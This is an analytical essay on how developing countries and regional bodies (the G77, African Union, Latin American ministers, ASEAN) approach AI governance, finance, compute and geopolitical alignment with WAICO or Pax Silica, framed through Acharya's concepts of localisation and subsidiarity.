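In Geneva, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 (2026), called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". This places AI in the part of the UN's work where developing countries have the most experience and rich countries have long accepted some duty to help. If AI were treated mainly as a security issue, the natural experts would be the governments and companies that build the most capable systems. The delegate endorsed safe and trustworthy AI, human oversight and safeguards against bias only near the end of the statement, and added that countries would need concrete support to put these principles into practice.

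The delegate then made four demands:

1. Capacity-building should become a permanent part of international cooperation and strengthen universities, regulators and research centres, instead of consisting of isolated training courses. Technology transfer should be part of it.
2. Governments should put the voluntary financing options into operation.
3. The Dialogue should connect discussion with implementation, by helping countries to find partners and expertise.
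4. The Panel, the Dialogue and the rest of the UN should work together more coherently.

The demand about finance is the most important, because the others cost money. The delegate made it cautiously, giving no sum, deadline or list of donors, and not naming the Global Fund, which the Group had named in April. Two months before the Dialogue, the Group of 77 (2026) had been blunter, declaring that "Voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks" and that measures restricting the flow of technology "must be carefully examined". The July statement included neither point.

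In 1974, governments wanted to change prices, regulate foreign companies and nationalise property, all of which would have cost somebody a great deal. The four demands of 2026 would not require any company to give up anything. This makes them easier to agree on, and may reflect a sensible lesson from the earlier failure, but it also means that rich countries can agree to them without doing anything.

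Civil society groups stayed closer to the older tradition. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), issued with the Forum's partner, the Global South Alliance, calls for publicly funded compute that the whole world could use and for "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle from climate law, every country has duties, but those that did most to cause the problem have heavier ones. It would give poorer countries a claim on richer ones, whereas the Group of 77 asked for voluntary contributions.

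Some of the Group's language reached the co-chairs' summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement. One is that AI holds promise for development provided that "capacity, not access alone, is built", and another is that closing the divides takes sustained investment. The wish for more coherence among existing initiatives also appears. Technology transfer has become "access to relevant technologies and resources", and the four areas include no financing commitment. Because the co-chairs wrote the summary themselves, it does not commit governments to any of its contents.

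The EJIL: Talk! article finds little common ground in the delegations' statements on basic principles of governance. The exception is access to AI and the ability to govern it, which the article suggests could produce commitments. If this is right, developing countries have moved the discussion to the subject that matters most to them.

### Why the votes on autonomous weapons look different

The resolution on the Dialogue excludes military AI, so governments discuss autonomous weapons separately. Many southern states want binding law on these weapons. At a meeting in Costa Rica in February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a treaty. West African governments made a similar call in Sierra Leone the next year.

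The General Assembly first voted on autonomous weapons in December 2023, when it adopted a resolution drafted by Austria that asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The vote was 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia and India voted against, and the United States voted in favour. A year later, 166 countries voted for consultations in New York and three voted against. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another text by 156 votes to 5, but this time the United States joined Russia in opposing it.

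Southern governments therefore do not oppose binding rules in general. Most of them would lose nothing from a ban on weapons they could not afford to build, and it might protect them. Binding rules on civilian AI could burden their own hospitals and start-ups, and these governments cannot get money by outvoting those who have it. India's position fits this explanation, since it has a large army and an industry that could make such weapons. However, its diplomats argued mainly that an existing forum in Geneva should handle the matter.

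The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so one military power can block a treaty on autonomous weapons there. Moving the question to the General Assembly avoids the veto, but a treaty that the United States, Russia and India refuse to join would leave the most likely users of these weapons free to build them. It might still do some good, as the ban on landmines did by making landmines disreputable even among some countries that did not join.

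### Has the new agenda brought money or compute?

Developing countries can reasonably claim to have changed what the UN talks about. AI came up in 128 of 194 General Assembly speeches in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), and access was one of the main concerns. Much of this increase would have happened anyway, because AI became so much more important.

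The majority does not control the whole UN agenda either. In the same week France, which held the presidency of the Security Council, convened the Council in New York for its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI. Developing countries had given this subject lower priority in Geneva eleven weeks earlier. The Council has 15 members, and no African or Latin American country has a veto.

The Group of 77's delegate said in Geneva that the Dialogue should be judged by whether more developing countries get knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships.

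In July 2025, the Secretary-General presented the financing report that governments had requested. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025) divides countries into five tiers. Those in tier 0, "AI nascent", have unreliable power and connectivity, little data and few experts, while those in tier 4 develop leading models. To leave tier 0, a country needs a minimum level of computing, data, skills and ability to reuse models that others have trained. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

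The tiers are meant to show which kind of finance suits which country. A loan for a data centre makes sense where paying customers will cover the repayments. In the two lowest tiers, returns are usually too low to attract enough private investment. The Secretary-General therefore suggests that these countries start with a small amount of local compute, supplemented by cloud services, and pay for it from taxes, philanthropy or aid. Grants matter most to these countries but are the hardest kind of finance to obtain.

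The central proposal is a $3 billion Global Fund for AI, equal to about 1 per cent of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. Divided equally among the Group of 77's members, the fund would give each about $22 million, enough for several hundred leading chips but not also for the building, electricity and engineers needed to run them. A fund that pooled machines by region, or concentrated on training and on adapting existing models, could do much more with the same money.

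In September 2026 the fund was still only a proposal (Schoemaker, 2026, *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*). By then the UN had begun a capacity-building network, with centres nominated in more than 20 countries. The UN marks the financing milestone as "Completed" on its tracking page for the Global Digital Compact, because the milestone was to submit the report.

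UN processes are often slow, but a fund can be set up quickly. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria opened in January 2002, nine months after Secretary-General Kofi Annan called for it. The leaders of the richest countries backed the idea within three months of his call. The AI fund has no comparable sponsor, and the United States, where most AI money is, opposes giving the UN a larger role. At the Security Council's meeting, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

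There is also little sign that the UN's new agenda has brought developing countries computing power. The chips that have reached Africa, such as Cassava's in South Africa, came through commercial deals. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) finds that most countries still have to choose between proprietary American systems and open Chinese models. The Geneva meeting produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" to link existing discussions, but Chatham House doubts it can counter this dependence on American and Chinese systems. So far, as in the 1970s, developing countries' efforts at the UN have produced a lot of text and very little money, although two years is a short time to judge by.

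### Would the money make dependence worse?

The Canadian researcher Bradley McNeil argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (2026) that success could also be a problem, because the UN has conflicting aims. It warns that a few companies have too much control over AI, but also wants every country to adopt AI quickly. Rapid adoption requires private investment, and even a locally owned data centre may depend on American suppliers, as Cassava's does. Adopting AI in this way gives the dominant firms more customers.

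McNeil applies this to the Global Fund. If technology companies contribute cloud credits, models and training courses instead of cash, the fund would get poor countries used to those companies' products. A health ministry that built its systems on donated credits would have to start paying or rebuild those systems when the credits ran out. McNeil accepts that the UN cannot force companies to give up control, but thinks it could at least admit the contradiction.

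The usual reply is that access has to come before more equal ownership. A government that has never run an AI system will find it hard to test or regulate one, or to negotiate a decent contract for one. According to the Secretary-General's report, countries can take part effectively in international discussions of AI governance only once they reach tier 1. Waiting for more equal ownership would also leave patients without tools that already work, such as the eye screening in India that the Scientific Panel describes.

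Both arguments have some merit, and much depends on what the money buys. Engineers' salaries, a server in a public university and an open-weight model would leave a country with something it could keep using if the donor lost interest, while cloud credits would not. The Secretary-General's report supports open and shared models, but it also recommends cloud services for the poorest countries, which is what worries McNeil. The fund's managers could address much of the objection by accepting only cash, or by requiring that recipients be able to move their data and software to another supplier, though companies would probably offer less as a result.

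The Group of 77 has noticed the danger. Its delegate said in Geneva that the next divide would be about "the capacity to shape technology" more than access to it, and the South Centre said there that access without the capability to use AI "does not amount to inclusion". *AI regulation talk*, published in the India-based digital magazine Bot Populi, is more pessimistic. It concludes that most of the world cannot catch up with Silicon Valley and should instead seek a binding global agreement and its own kind of AI, but it does not explain why the United States would sign such an agreement.

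### The decisions of 2027

The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs are UN ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. Their task is harder than their predecessors', because resolution 79/325 requires them to consult governments and find "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. These will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

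Emrys Schoemaker, who works on digital policy at the United Nations University, thinks the scope of that review matters more than most people realise. A narrow review would check progress on the Compact paragraph by paragraph. A broad one could also examine arrangements created outside it, including the G7's code of conduct and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 members. Countries outside those groups have no right to be heard in them, and a broad review would give them one place to raise objections. He also recommends that governments review each other's AI policies, as they already do with human rights records at the UN. This would cost little and would not require any country to give up sovereignty.

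The Group of 77 will have to decide how much it values consensus. It could put a stronger text to a vote and win, as it did in December 1974, but the governments and companies that would have to provide the money could then ignore the result. If the group insists on agreement, the United States can weaken or block the text, and the group may get no more than a promise of voluntary finance. Meeting in New York, where nearly all small countries have a permanent mission, suits them better than meeting in Geneva, but any AI specialists they have will still need travel funding to attend.

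## Regional initiatives in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia

Developing countries that get little money or binding law from the UN can also work with their neighbours. Since 2023, the African Union (AU), Latin American ministers and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have all adopted texts on AI. The United States has no vote in these groups, so it cannot block a text as it can at the UN. But many of the ideas in these texts come from UNESCO, Europe and Britain, so it is debatable how far the texts are the regions' own.

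### Localisation and subsidiarity

In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), the Indian-born scholar Amitav Acharya argues that regions usually localise outside ideas rather than simply accepting or rejecting them. Local people rework an idea until it fits their own beliefs and practices. He took the concept of localisation from historians of Southeast Asia. Rulers there had sought out Hindu ideas about kingship because these raised their standing, but they kept the older belief in a ruler's innate spiritual power.

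Acharya describes localisation in stages. People first resist an outside idea because they fear it will undermine their existing norms. Then credible local figures present it as useful. They prune the parts that don't fit and graft the rest onto an existing norm, and finally they create new instruments in which the local influence remains visible. Localisation is most likely when people consider their existing norms sound but inadequate for a new problem.

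His main case is ASEAN in the 1990s. Its members adopted the European idea of common security under the name "cooperative security", and this led to a new security forum for the wider region. A later proposal for "flexible engagement" mostly failed because it would have weakened their rule against interfering in one another's internal affairs.

In *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders* (2011), Acharya adds the concept of subsidiarity, the process by which local actors make rules to protect their autonomy from powerful outsiders who dominate, neglect or abuse them. His example is the campaign by Third World leaders against Cold War alliances such as the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization.

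Applied to a text on AI, the two concepts suggest looking for different evidence.

| | Localisation | Subsidiarity |
|---|---|---|
| Outside texts | The authors cite them as models | The authors treat outside control or neglect as the problem |
| Content | Outside ideas, with parts dropped or tied to local norms | New rules that limit what outsiders can do or own |
| Institutions | An existing body takes on a new task | The region creates its own funds, suppliers or experts |
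| What would count against it | The text copies its model, or outsiders drove it | The rule restricts no outsider |

Borrowed vocabulary is weak evidence of localisation. Capie, a scholar of Southeast Asian security, studied the "responsibility to protect", the principle that states must shield people from mass atrocities. Some governments in the region used its language, but he saw few signs that local actors were driving its adoption, and concluded that they had not localised it. *Circular Dynamics of International Norms and Institutions* (2025) finds that localised ideas often spread to other places and up into international institutions, which also makes it hard to say where an idea is foreign.

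### The African Union's strategy

The African Union's Executive Council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. The strategy acknowledges technical support from UNESCO and names several UNESCO staff as contributors. It advises African governments to consider "emerging best practices", such as the EU's AI Act, Canada's AI and Data Act and British AI regulation. Two of these are odd choices, because the Canadian bill never became law and Britain had no general AI law. The strategy cites a British government paper written for the Bletchley summit for a list of the digital, political and physical threats from generative AI.

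The African Union also adapted what it borrowed. It tied human rights to the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, and ethics to Ubuntu, which it describes as respect for the community over the individual. It gave much more space than the Bletchley Declaration to peace and security, including the danger that an AI system wrongly predicts a conflict and each side arms itself in response. It left out the bans and fines in the EU's law. The strategy is not binding, and national governments are supposed to turn it into policy. Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, expect it to guide countries that are writing their own rules.

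A treaty would have had more legal force but might have taken a long time. The African Union's convention on cybersecurity and personal data, adopted in 2014, took nine years to reach the 15 ratifications it needed to take effect.

The strategy is mainly an example of localisation. AU officials led the work, and the AU, an existing organisation, took on a new task to advance Agenda 2063, its long-term development plan. A few passages fit subsidiarity better. One principle is "Local First". The strategy also says that AI development should depend primarily on African governments and companies "to ensure sovereign AI capabilities", though it later proposes a regional fund that would draw on international development money and philanthropy.

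The boldest proposal, which has received little attention, is for a regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to develop large AI systems that could significantly affect African societies. If this covered models built in California, it would go further than anything governments agreed at the Bletchley summit, but the African Union has no means of making a Californian company apply.

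The timetable is slow for AI. Governments and the AU have until the end of 2026 to set up governance frameworks, an advisory board and centres of excellence. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start in 2028, when the most capable models of July 2024 will be more than three years old.

Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, argue that regional frameworks also need strong national institutions, and cite Kenya as a warning. During the protests against new taxes in June 2024, networks of accounts, some with AI-generated profile pictures, promoted pro-government hashtags. They also spread AI-generated images of demonstrators with Russian flags to suggest foreign meddling. The AU's strategy recommends independent oversight bodies in each country, but some of the governments that would have to create them are those that most need oversight. Subsidiarity, which protects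 a region's governments from outsiders, also does not protect Kenyan protesters from their own state.

### The Kigali declaration and its $60 billion fund

In April 2025 Rwanda hosted the first Global AI Summit on Africa, which ended with a declaration. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the AU, the digital development alliance Smart Africa and 52 states as signatories. The only African UN members missing from the list are the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Tanzania.

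The ministers and officials who signed promised:

- "sovereign compute infrastructure" serving every region of the continent;
- an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI;
- shared African datasets and open models;
- a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, from public, private and philanthropic sources.

They also endorsed an African scientific panel on AI and an Africa AI Council. The promise on procurement is close to Acharya's concept of subsidiarity, because it would favour an African supplier over Microsoft or Alibaba. The fund would give African developers an alternative to foreign investors. The declaration's overall aims therefore fit subsidiarity, although it also acknowledges the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits.

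Foreign support complicates this reading but does not refute it. According to The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI declaration at global summit* (2025), the Gates Foundation supported the launch. The facilitators were Smart Africa, the African technology firm Qhala and a Rwandan centre that belongs to a World Economic Forum network. Africans can still write their own rules at a meeting that a foreign foundation pays for, but the result would be harder to call autonomous if the foundation also paid for most of the fund.

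Kapur (2025), in *AGI vs. AAI*, reports that Nigeria's communications minister, Bosun Tijani, wanted countries to decide what they would use AI for before turning to questions such as digital sovereignty. Kapur considers this practical attitude one of the summit's most significant outcomes. Companies in Silicon Valley pursue systems that might match people at almost everything, while much of the Global South wants tools that work on a refurbished phone with an unreliable internet connection. He concedes that such tools may not find enough users.

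The fund has made little visible progress. It was still "prospective" in the month of the summit, according to CIPESA's *Why It’s Not Yet Uhuru for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*. Nine months later, News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) described it as "largely on paper". It had no funding formula or public timetable, and nobody had settled how governments, development banks and investors would share the cost. Officials had also missed two dates for announcing the AI Council's members. African governments are short of money, with public debt averaging 66 per cent of GDP in 2024 and more than 20 countries in debt distress or at high risk of it. Yet the sum they promised is 20 times that of the UN's proposed Global Fund for AI, which also lacks a sponsor.

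Politicians and development banks have since announced other funds:

- The African Development Bank and the UN's development programme launched a $10 billion initiative in February 2026. In October they were still working to move it "from launch to delivery", as UNDP (2026) put it.
- East African ministers proposed a regional fund to help turn local inventions into businesses, iAfrica reports.
- In November 2026 Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, proposed a separate $10 billion fund as the anchor of a wider $50 billion effort, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*.

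These proposals may go to the same donors, and each new announcement makes the last one easier to forget. Private money is scarce too. Launch Base Africa (2026), which tracks publicly disclosed deals, counted about 14 investments in African AI start-ups in the first half of 2026, worth roughly $16 million, or less than 0.03 per cent of $60 billion. In 2025 a single company, Intella, raised $12.5 million.

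### Plans for an African safety institute

The AU's strategy calls for a centre of excellence to analyse AI's risks to Africa's digital systems, democratic institutions and infrastructure, and for an annual conference on AI safety. Under the strategy, the AU Commission would also lead Africa's part in debates about existential risks. Segun, Adams and colleagues go further in their agenda for African AI safety, proposing an African AI Safety Institute and an early-warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages.

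Rachel Adams also contributed to the AU's strategy, which the African Observatory on Responsible AI would help carry out. The observatory is a flagship project of the research centre she leads, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). Acharya calls people like Adams "insider proponents" and considers them essential to localisation, because audiences trust them more than they trust outsiders. The idea of a safety institute came from London, but Africans are now arguing for it and have changed what it would test.

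A shared institute for testing AI models makes sense because few African governments could staff their own. It would have no more right to examine a company's unreleased models than existing institutes have. But it would not need permission to test open-weight models, so it could start by testing them in Hausa or Tigrinya.

### Latin America's declarations and Latam-GPT

Latin American ministers adopted their first three joint declarations on AI ethics in 2023 and 2024, none of them binding. Sengupta describes the first, adopted in Santiago in October 2023, as based on UNESCO's Recommendation, with principles such as proportionality, fairness and gender equality, and notes that it led to an intergovernmental council. The second, adopted in Montevideo in 2024, came with a roadmap for 2024 and 2025 that prioritised regulation, talent, vulnerable groups, the environment and capacity-building.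 Ministers also agreed to meet every year to review progress. The third, adopted in Cartagena the same year, was partly meant to strengthen the region's cooperation on the UN's Global Digital Compact.

The Santiago and Montevideo texts are a mild case of localisation. Chile and Uruguay were willing hosts, and the region added its own council and roadmap. But UNESCO helped organise both meetings, and the principles stay close to its Recommendation. Latin American governments had themselves adopted the Recommendation in 2021, so it was not entirely foreign to the region.

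Weak regional institutions help explain UNESCO's large role in Latin American AI governance. The Community of Latin American and Caribbean States covers 33 countries but has no permanent secretariat. Six of the 12 members of the Union of South American Nations suspended their participation in 2018. Latin America therefore has no equivalent of the African Union Commission, whose staff can keep working on AI between summits.

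Researchers have cooperated more closely than ministers. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) developed the language model Latam-GPT with dozens of universities, libraries and other institutions across the region. The partners wanted a model that contained more information about Latin America than those trained mostly on English text. They gathered more than eight terabytes of data, largely in Spanish and Portuguese, and CENIA presented the first version of the model in February 2026.

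The model had cost about $550,000, funded mostly by CENIA and the regional development bank CAF. That would buy roughly two servers with eight leading chips each. CENIA saved money by adapting Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 instead of training one from scratch, and by renting machines from Amazon. It plans to use a supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile for later versions.

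Acharya's concepts describe rules, so they apply only loosely to a language model. The motive for building the model resembles subsidiarity, since his definition includes neglect by powerful outsiders, and foreign developers had neglected the region's texts. But its builders relied on two American companies for the base model and cloud computing. This reliance is limited, because they have already downloaded the base model and can switch cloud providers.

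Latam-GPT is meant as a base for tools that others build, for example for schools or public offices. It was never going to compete with frontier models, so it makes more sense to compare it with the Llama model it came from. If it answers questions about Peruvian law or Colombian history no better than Llama does, the project has produced little that users would notice. Even then, the partners could use the data they collected to adapt a stronger model.

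### Southeast Asia's guides and Vietnam's law

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. It advises companies on the commercial use of non-generative AI under seven principles, including transparency, fairness and human-centricity. In January 2025, the ministers added a guide to generative AI that covers testing, incident reporting, the labelling of AI-generated content and alignment research. Both guides are voluntary and follow frameworks that Singapore had already written for its own companies.

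Reuters reported in October 2023 that officials had sent a confidential draft of ASEAN's first guide to companies including Meta, IBM and Google for comment. European officials had been encouraging Asian governments to adopt rules like the EU's. ASEAN chose a voluntary approach, which the companies had good reason to want. It might well have done so without their comments, because its members decide by consensus and dislike telling one another how to govern.

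The guides are therefore an example of localisation. Officials fitted widely shared principles, such as transparency and accountability, to ASEAN's long-standing norm of non-interference by leaving every government free to ignore them. The guides also illustrate the upward spread that *Circular Dynamics* describes, since Singapore had localised the principles first. They do not amount to subsidiarity, even if the refusal to follow Europe can be read as a defence of autonomy, because subsidiarity requires a rule that restrains outsiders and voluntary guides do not restrain companies such as Google.

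ASEAN has also taken up the idea of AI safety institutes. In October 2025 its leaders backed a regional AI safety network that Malaysia had promoted. Singapore brings experience from its own institute, which Sengupta says has concentrated on multilingual testing, content authenticity and safeguards for AI in public services. In Acharya's terms, ASEAN has responded to a foreign idea by expanding its work while keeping its goals and methods.

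Vietnam's National Assembly passed a binding AI law in December 2025, and most of it took effect in March 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it sets stricter requirements for higher-risk systems. The law does not conflict with ASEAN's guides, which leave members free to legislate, but it makes the guides' goal of compatible rules across the region harder to achieve. For example, a company in Singapore that follows the guides may still have to change its product to sell it in Vietnam.

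### The three regions compared

| | Africa | Latin America | Southeast Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None; members write their own laws | None; members write their own laws | None regionally; binding law in Vietnam |
| Budget | $60 billion promised, "largely on paper" in January 2026 | No common AI fund; about $550,000 for Latam-GPT | No common AI fund |
| Compute | Regional centres promised; one South African centre already shared | Rented from Amazon for Latam-GPT; university supercomputer planned | National and commercial, mostly in Singapore and Malaysia |
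| Frontier risk | Existential risks mentioned; safety centre planned | Little attention | Alignment research in the 2025 guide; regional safety network |
| Foreign support | UNESCO, Gates Foundation | UNESCO | Foreign companies commented on the first guide |
| Classification | AU strategy: localisation. Kigali: subsidiarity in aim | Declarations: localisation. Latam-GPT: a similar motive to subsidiarity | Localisation |

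Of the three regions, Africa has the least compute and has made the strongest claims to sovereignty, while Southeast Asia has the most compute and has written the mildest texts. This may be partly because Singapore and Malaysia earn money from foreign data centres and could lose some of it under an "ASEAN-first" rule, whereas most African governments have few such investments to put at risk. ASEAN's habit of avoiding binding rules, which long predates its data centres, also matters.

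The classification does not measure quality. Localisation can produce a better law than a region would write from scratch, and a government can invoke autonomy to protect an incompetent local supplier. The classification does help identify what to check. The test for ASEAN's guides is whether companies change their behaviour, while the test for the Kigali declaration is whether African buyers and developers come to depend less on foreign ones.

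### Papers without capacity

Sceptics say that regional bodies produce documents their members cannot implement. SAIIA argues that states can have data protection laws and AI strategies but still lack "functional sovereignty" because outsiders control the infrastructure, models and standards.

In April 2026, South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national AI policy because at least six of its 67 academic references were fabricated. The cabinet had approved the draft weeks earlier. Malatsi's department had used generative AI to write it and had not verified the results. The false references discredited some sensible ideas in the draft, including a national AI commission and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI.

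This was a failure of capacity, but an easy one to prevent. A careful official could have checked 67 references in a few days without any AI hardware. To South Africa's credit, the errors came out at the draft stage, and the minister withdrew the text instead of defending it.

Electricity is a harder constraint. SAIIA reports that Kenya suspended a billion-dollar data centre in May 2026 because it would have used a third of the country's generating capacity. No declaration could have solved that problem, and it will repeatedly hinder efforts to build the sovereign compute promised in every region.

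Africans have nonetheless built computing infrastructure, language models and applications. South Africa's state-owned supercomputing centre already serves researchers elsewhere in the region, and Cassava has its Nvidia-based data centre. Lelapa AI, the South African company behind the language model InkubaLM, is training small models for at least 13 African languages, according to Kapur. Kenyan farmers can diagnose crop diseases with PlantVillage Nuru, an application that works offline.

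Sceptics can fairly reply that none of this came from the AU's strategy or the Kigali declaration. Cassava's centre is a commercial venture, and Tombe and Kilungu point out that Google helps fund the Masakhane hub for African languages. According to News Ghana, fewer than a dozen African countries had comprehensive AI strategies in 2025, so the continental strategy had not yet led most governments to write their own.

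But some of the promises need very little capacity. An "Africa-first" rule could begin without waiting for the $60 billion. A health ministry could try Lelapa's translation models before paying for a foreign one, and buy them if they work. This would give Lelapa a customer and the ministry a supplier it could hold accountable.

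## Does the Global South have a common position on AI?

Whether the Global South has a common position on AI depends on the issue and on which countries are counted as part of it. Most African governments have promised to favour local suppliers of AI, while Southeast Asian governments have not. Yet both belong to the Group of 77, and one delegate, from Uruguay, spoke for them in Geneva in July 2026.

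### Four definitions and six countries

Income is the simplest criterion. The World Bank sorts countries by national income per person, and one could define the Global South as every country below its high-income line. This would leave out the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where income per person is nearly 20 times India's. China was only a few hundred dollars below the line in 2024, but crossing it would not improve China's access to chips.

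Defining the Global South by colonial history would include the UAE, because Britain controlled its foreign relations until 1971. It would also include the United States and Australia, unless the definition excluded countries where settlers took over the state. But that could also exclude South American countries such as Brazil, where the elites who led independence in 1822 were largely of Portuguese descent and slavery continued until 1888. Quijano's idea of coloniality, the persistence of colonial hierarchies after independence, fits such cases better than formal colonial rule does.

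Developing countries founded the Group of 77 at a UN trade conference in 1964. Its membership is easy to check, but it depends on each government's choice. Mexico left after joining the OECD in 1994, but Chile and Costa Rica stayed when they joined the OECD later. The Group lists China as a member, but the Chinese government does not consider itself one, so the Group issues statements as "the Group of 77 and China".

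The last definition separates countries that make and own AI from those that mainly buy it and supply its makers and owners with labour, minerals and electricity.

| | Income group (World Bank, 2025) | Colonial history | Group of 77 | Place in the AI supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Upper-middle | Never wholly colonised; foreign-run ports, Japanese occupation | Partner, by its own account | Core in models; dependent for its best chips |
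| India | Lower-middle | British rule until 1947 | Member | Sells software services; imports chips |
| UAE | High | British protection until 1971 | Member | Owns large data centres; imports chips |
| Brazil | Upper-middle | Portuguese rule until 1822 | Member | Hosts older chips; mostly buys AI |
| Kenya | Lower-middle | British rule until 1963 | Member | Labels data; buys AI |
| Paraguay | Upper-middle | Spanish rule until 1811 | Member | Offers electricity and minerals |

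Kenya and Paraguay are southern by all four definitions, but none of the definitions would have predicted which initiatives the two countries joined in 2026. Kenya joined an AI organisation founded by China, according to the technology site ITEdgeNews, and Paraguay joined an American supply-chain pact.

### BRICS, Shanghai and Washington

In July 2025, the leaders of BRICS, whose members include Brazil, China, India and the UAE, issued a statement in Rio de Janeiro calling for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. *From Davos to New Delhi, Rupture of Global Order Tests AI Governance* (Gillwald, 2026) quotes their warning that "the proliferation of governance initiatives" could worsen existing asymmetries and make global governance less legitimate. A year later, all four of these governments had joined new initiatives, and two of them had joined rivals to the ones the other two joined.

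Gillwald, a South African policy researcher, considers the BRICS statement far stronger than anything the G20 produced on AI that year. South Africa, which held the G20 presidency, wanted ministers to adopt declarations on AI and data but had to settle for chair's statements. Gillwald blames this on Western democracies and on international agencies afraid of losing American funding. BRICS leaders had an easier task because the United States did not take part in their talks.

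On 16 July 2026, ten days after the Dialogue opened in Geneva, China, Brazil and 27 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The signatories included Russia, Cuba and Venezuela, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian states, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

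President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as China's answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But WAICO includes Russia, Belarus and Serbia, which are rarely counted as part of the Global South. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports. Divided equally among the Group of 77, these places would come to about seven per country each year.

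India and the UAE joined Pax Silica, which the United States launched in 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI models. *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs) also lists Qatar, the Philippines, Costa Rica and Singapore as members, and *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) adds Argentina. Paraguay became the 26th signatory in October, pledging hydropower and critical minerals (*Paraguay Joins US AI Pact as Member No. 26*, The Rio Times, 2026). At least eight members of the Group of 77 have therefore joined.

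Paraguay had good reasons to choose Washington. Its dams produce far more electricity than it uses, and because it recognises Taiwan instead of the government in Beijing, it had little to gain in Shanghai. It is unclear what Paraguay will get from the pact. Prokerala's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026) notes that the two governments spoke of building "super intelligence infrastructure in the Americas" but named no project, company or sum of money. Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics find the pact non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

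American officials nonetheless want Pax Silica to be exclusive. Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter, described in The Jerusalem Post, telling 35 governments they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives". "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the officials wrote. They had not sent the letter when Reuters reported on it. The obvious target was Kazakhstan, the only country known to have joined both the American and Chinese groupings. According to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, Kazakhstan needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules.

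The South has not divided into two camps, because more than half of the Group of 77 has joined neither grouping. The two groupings have 64 members between them, counting Kazakhstan twice, which is less than half the Group's membership.

Membership in WAICO or Pax Silica also gives countries little protection from US chip rules. When the US government tightened those rules in November 2026, it required licences for shipments to Brazil and Indonesia, both founders of WAICO, and to Singapore, a member of Pax Silica.

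### What the six governments want

All six governments want more computing power or a share of the money from supplying it, so they compete for the same chips and investors. The UAE has the most to spend, and its diplomacy reflects this. It buys American chips. It also co-chaired the UN telecommunications agency's 2025 AI Governance Dialogue with France (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*). In November 2025 it promised $1 billion for AI projects in Africa, a third of what the UN wants for its Global Fund. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the UAE also works with China on its AI capacity, and that American officials worry about India's dependence on Chinese technology.

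These governments have no serious dispute about open models. Chinese officials promote them most actively. In July 2026 the chair of China's annual AI conference called openness vital to inclusive development, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). The chair also asked governments to respect companies' "independent choices", so the statement does not commit any Chinese firm to keep releasing its models. India and the UAE signed an American text that supports both open and closed models, reproduced in the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

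In practice, countries may be choosing between suppliers. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that Saif Khan, a former US official, expects much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models over American frontier models. Yet The Jerusalem Post reports that the Chinese government is considering limits on foreign access to some of the country's leading models.

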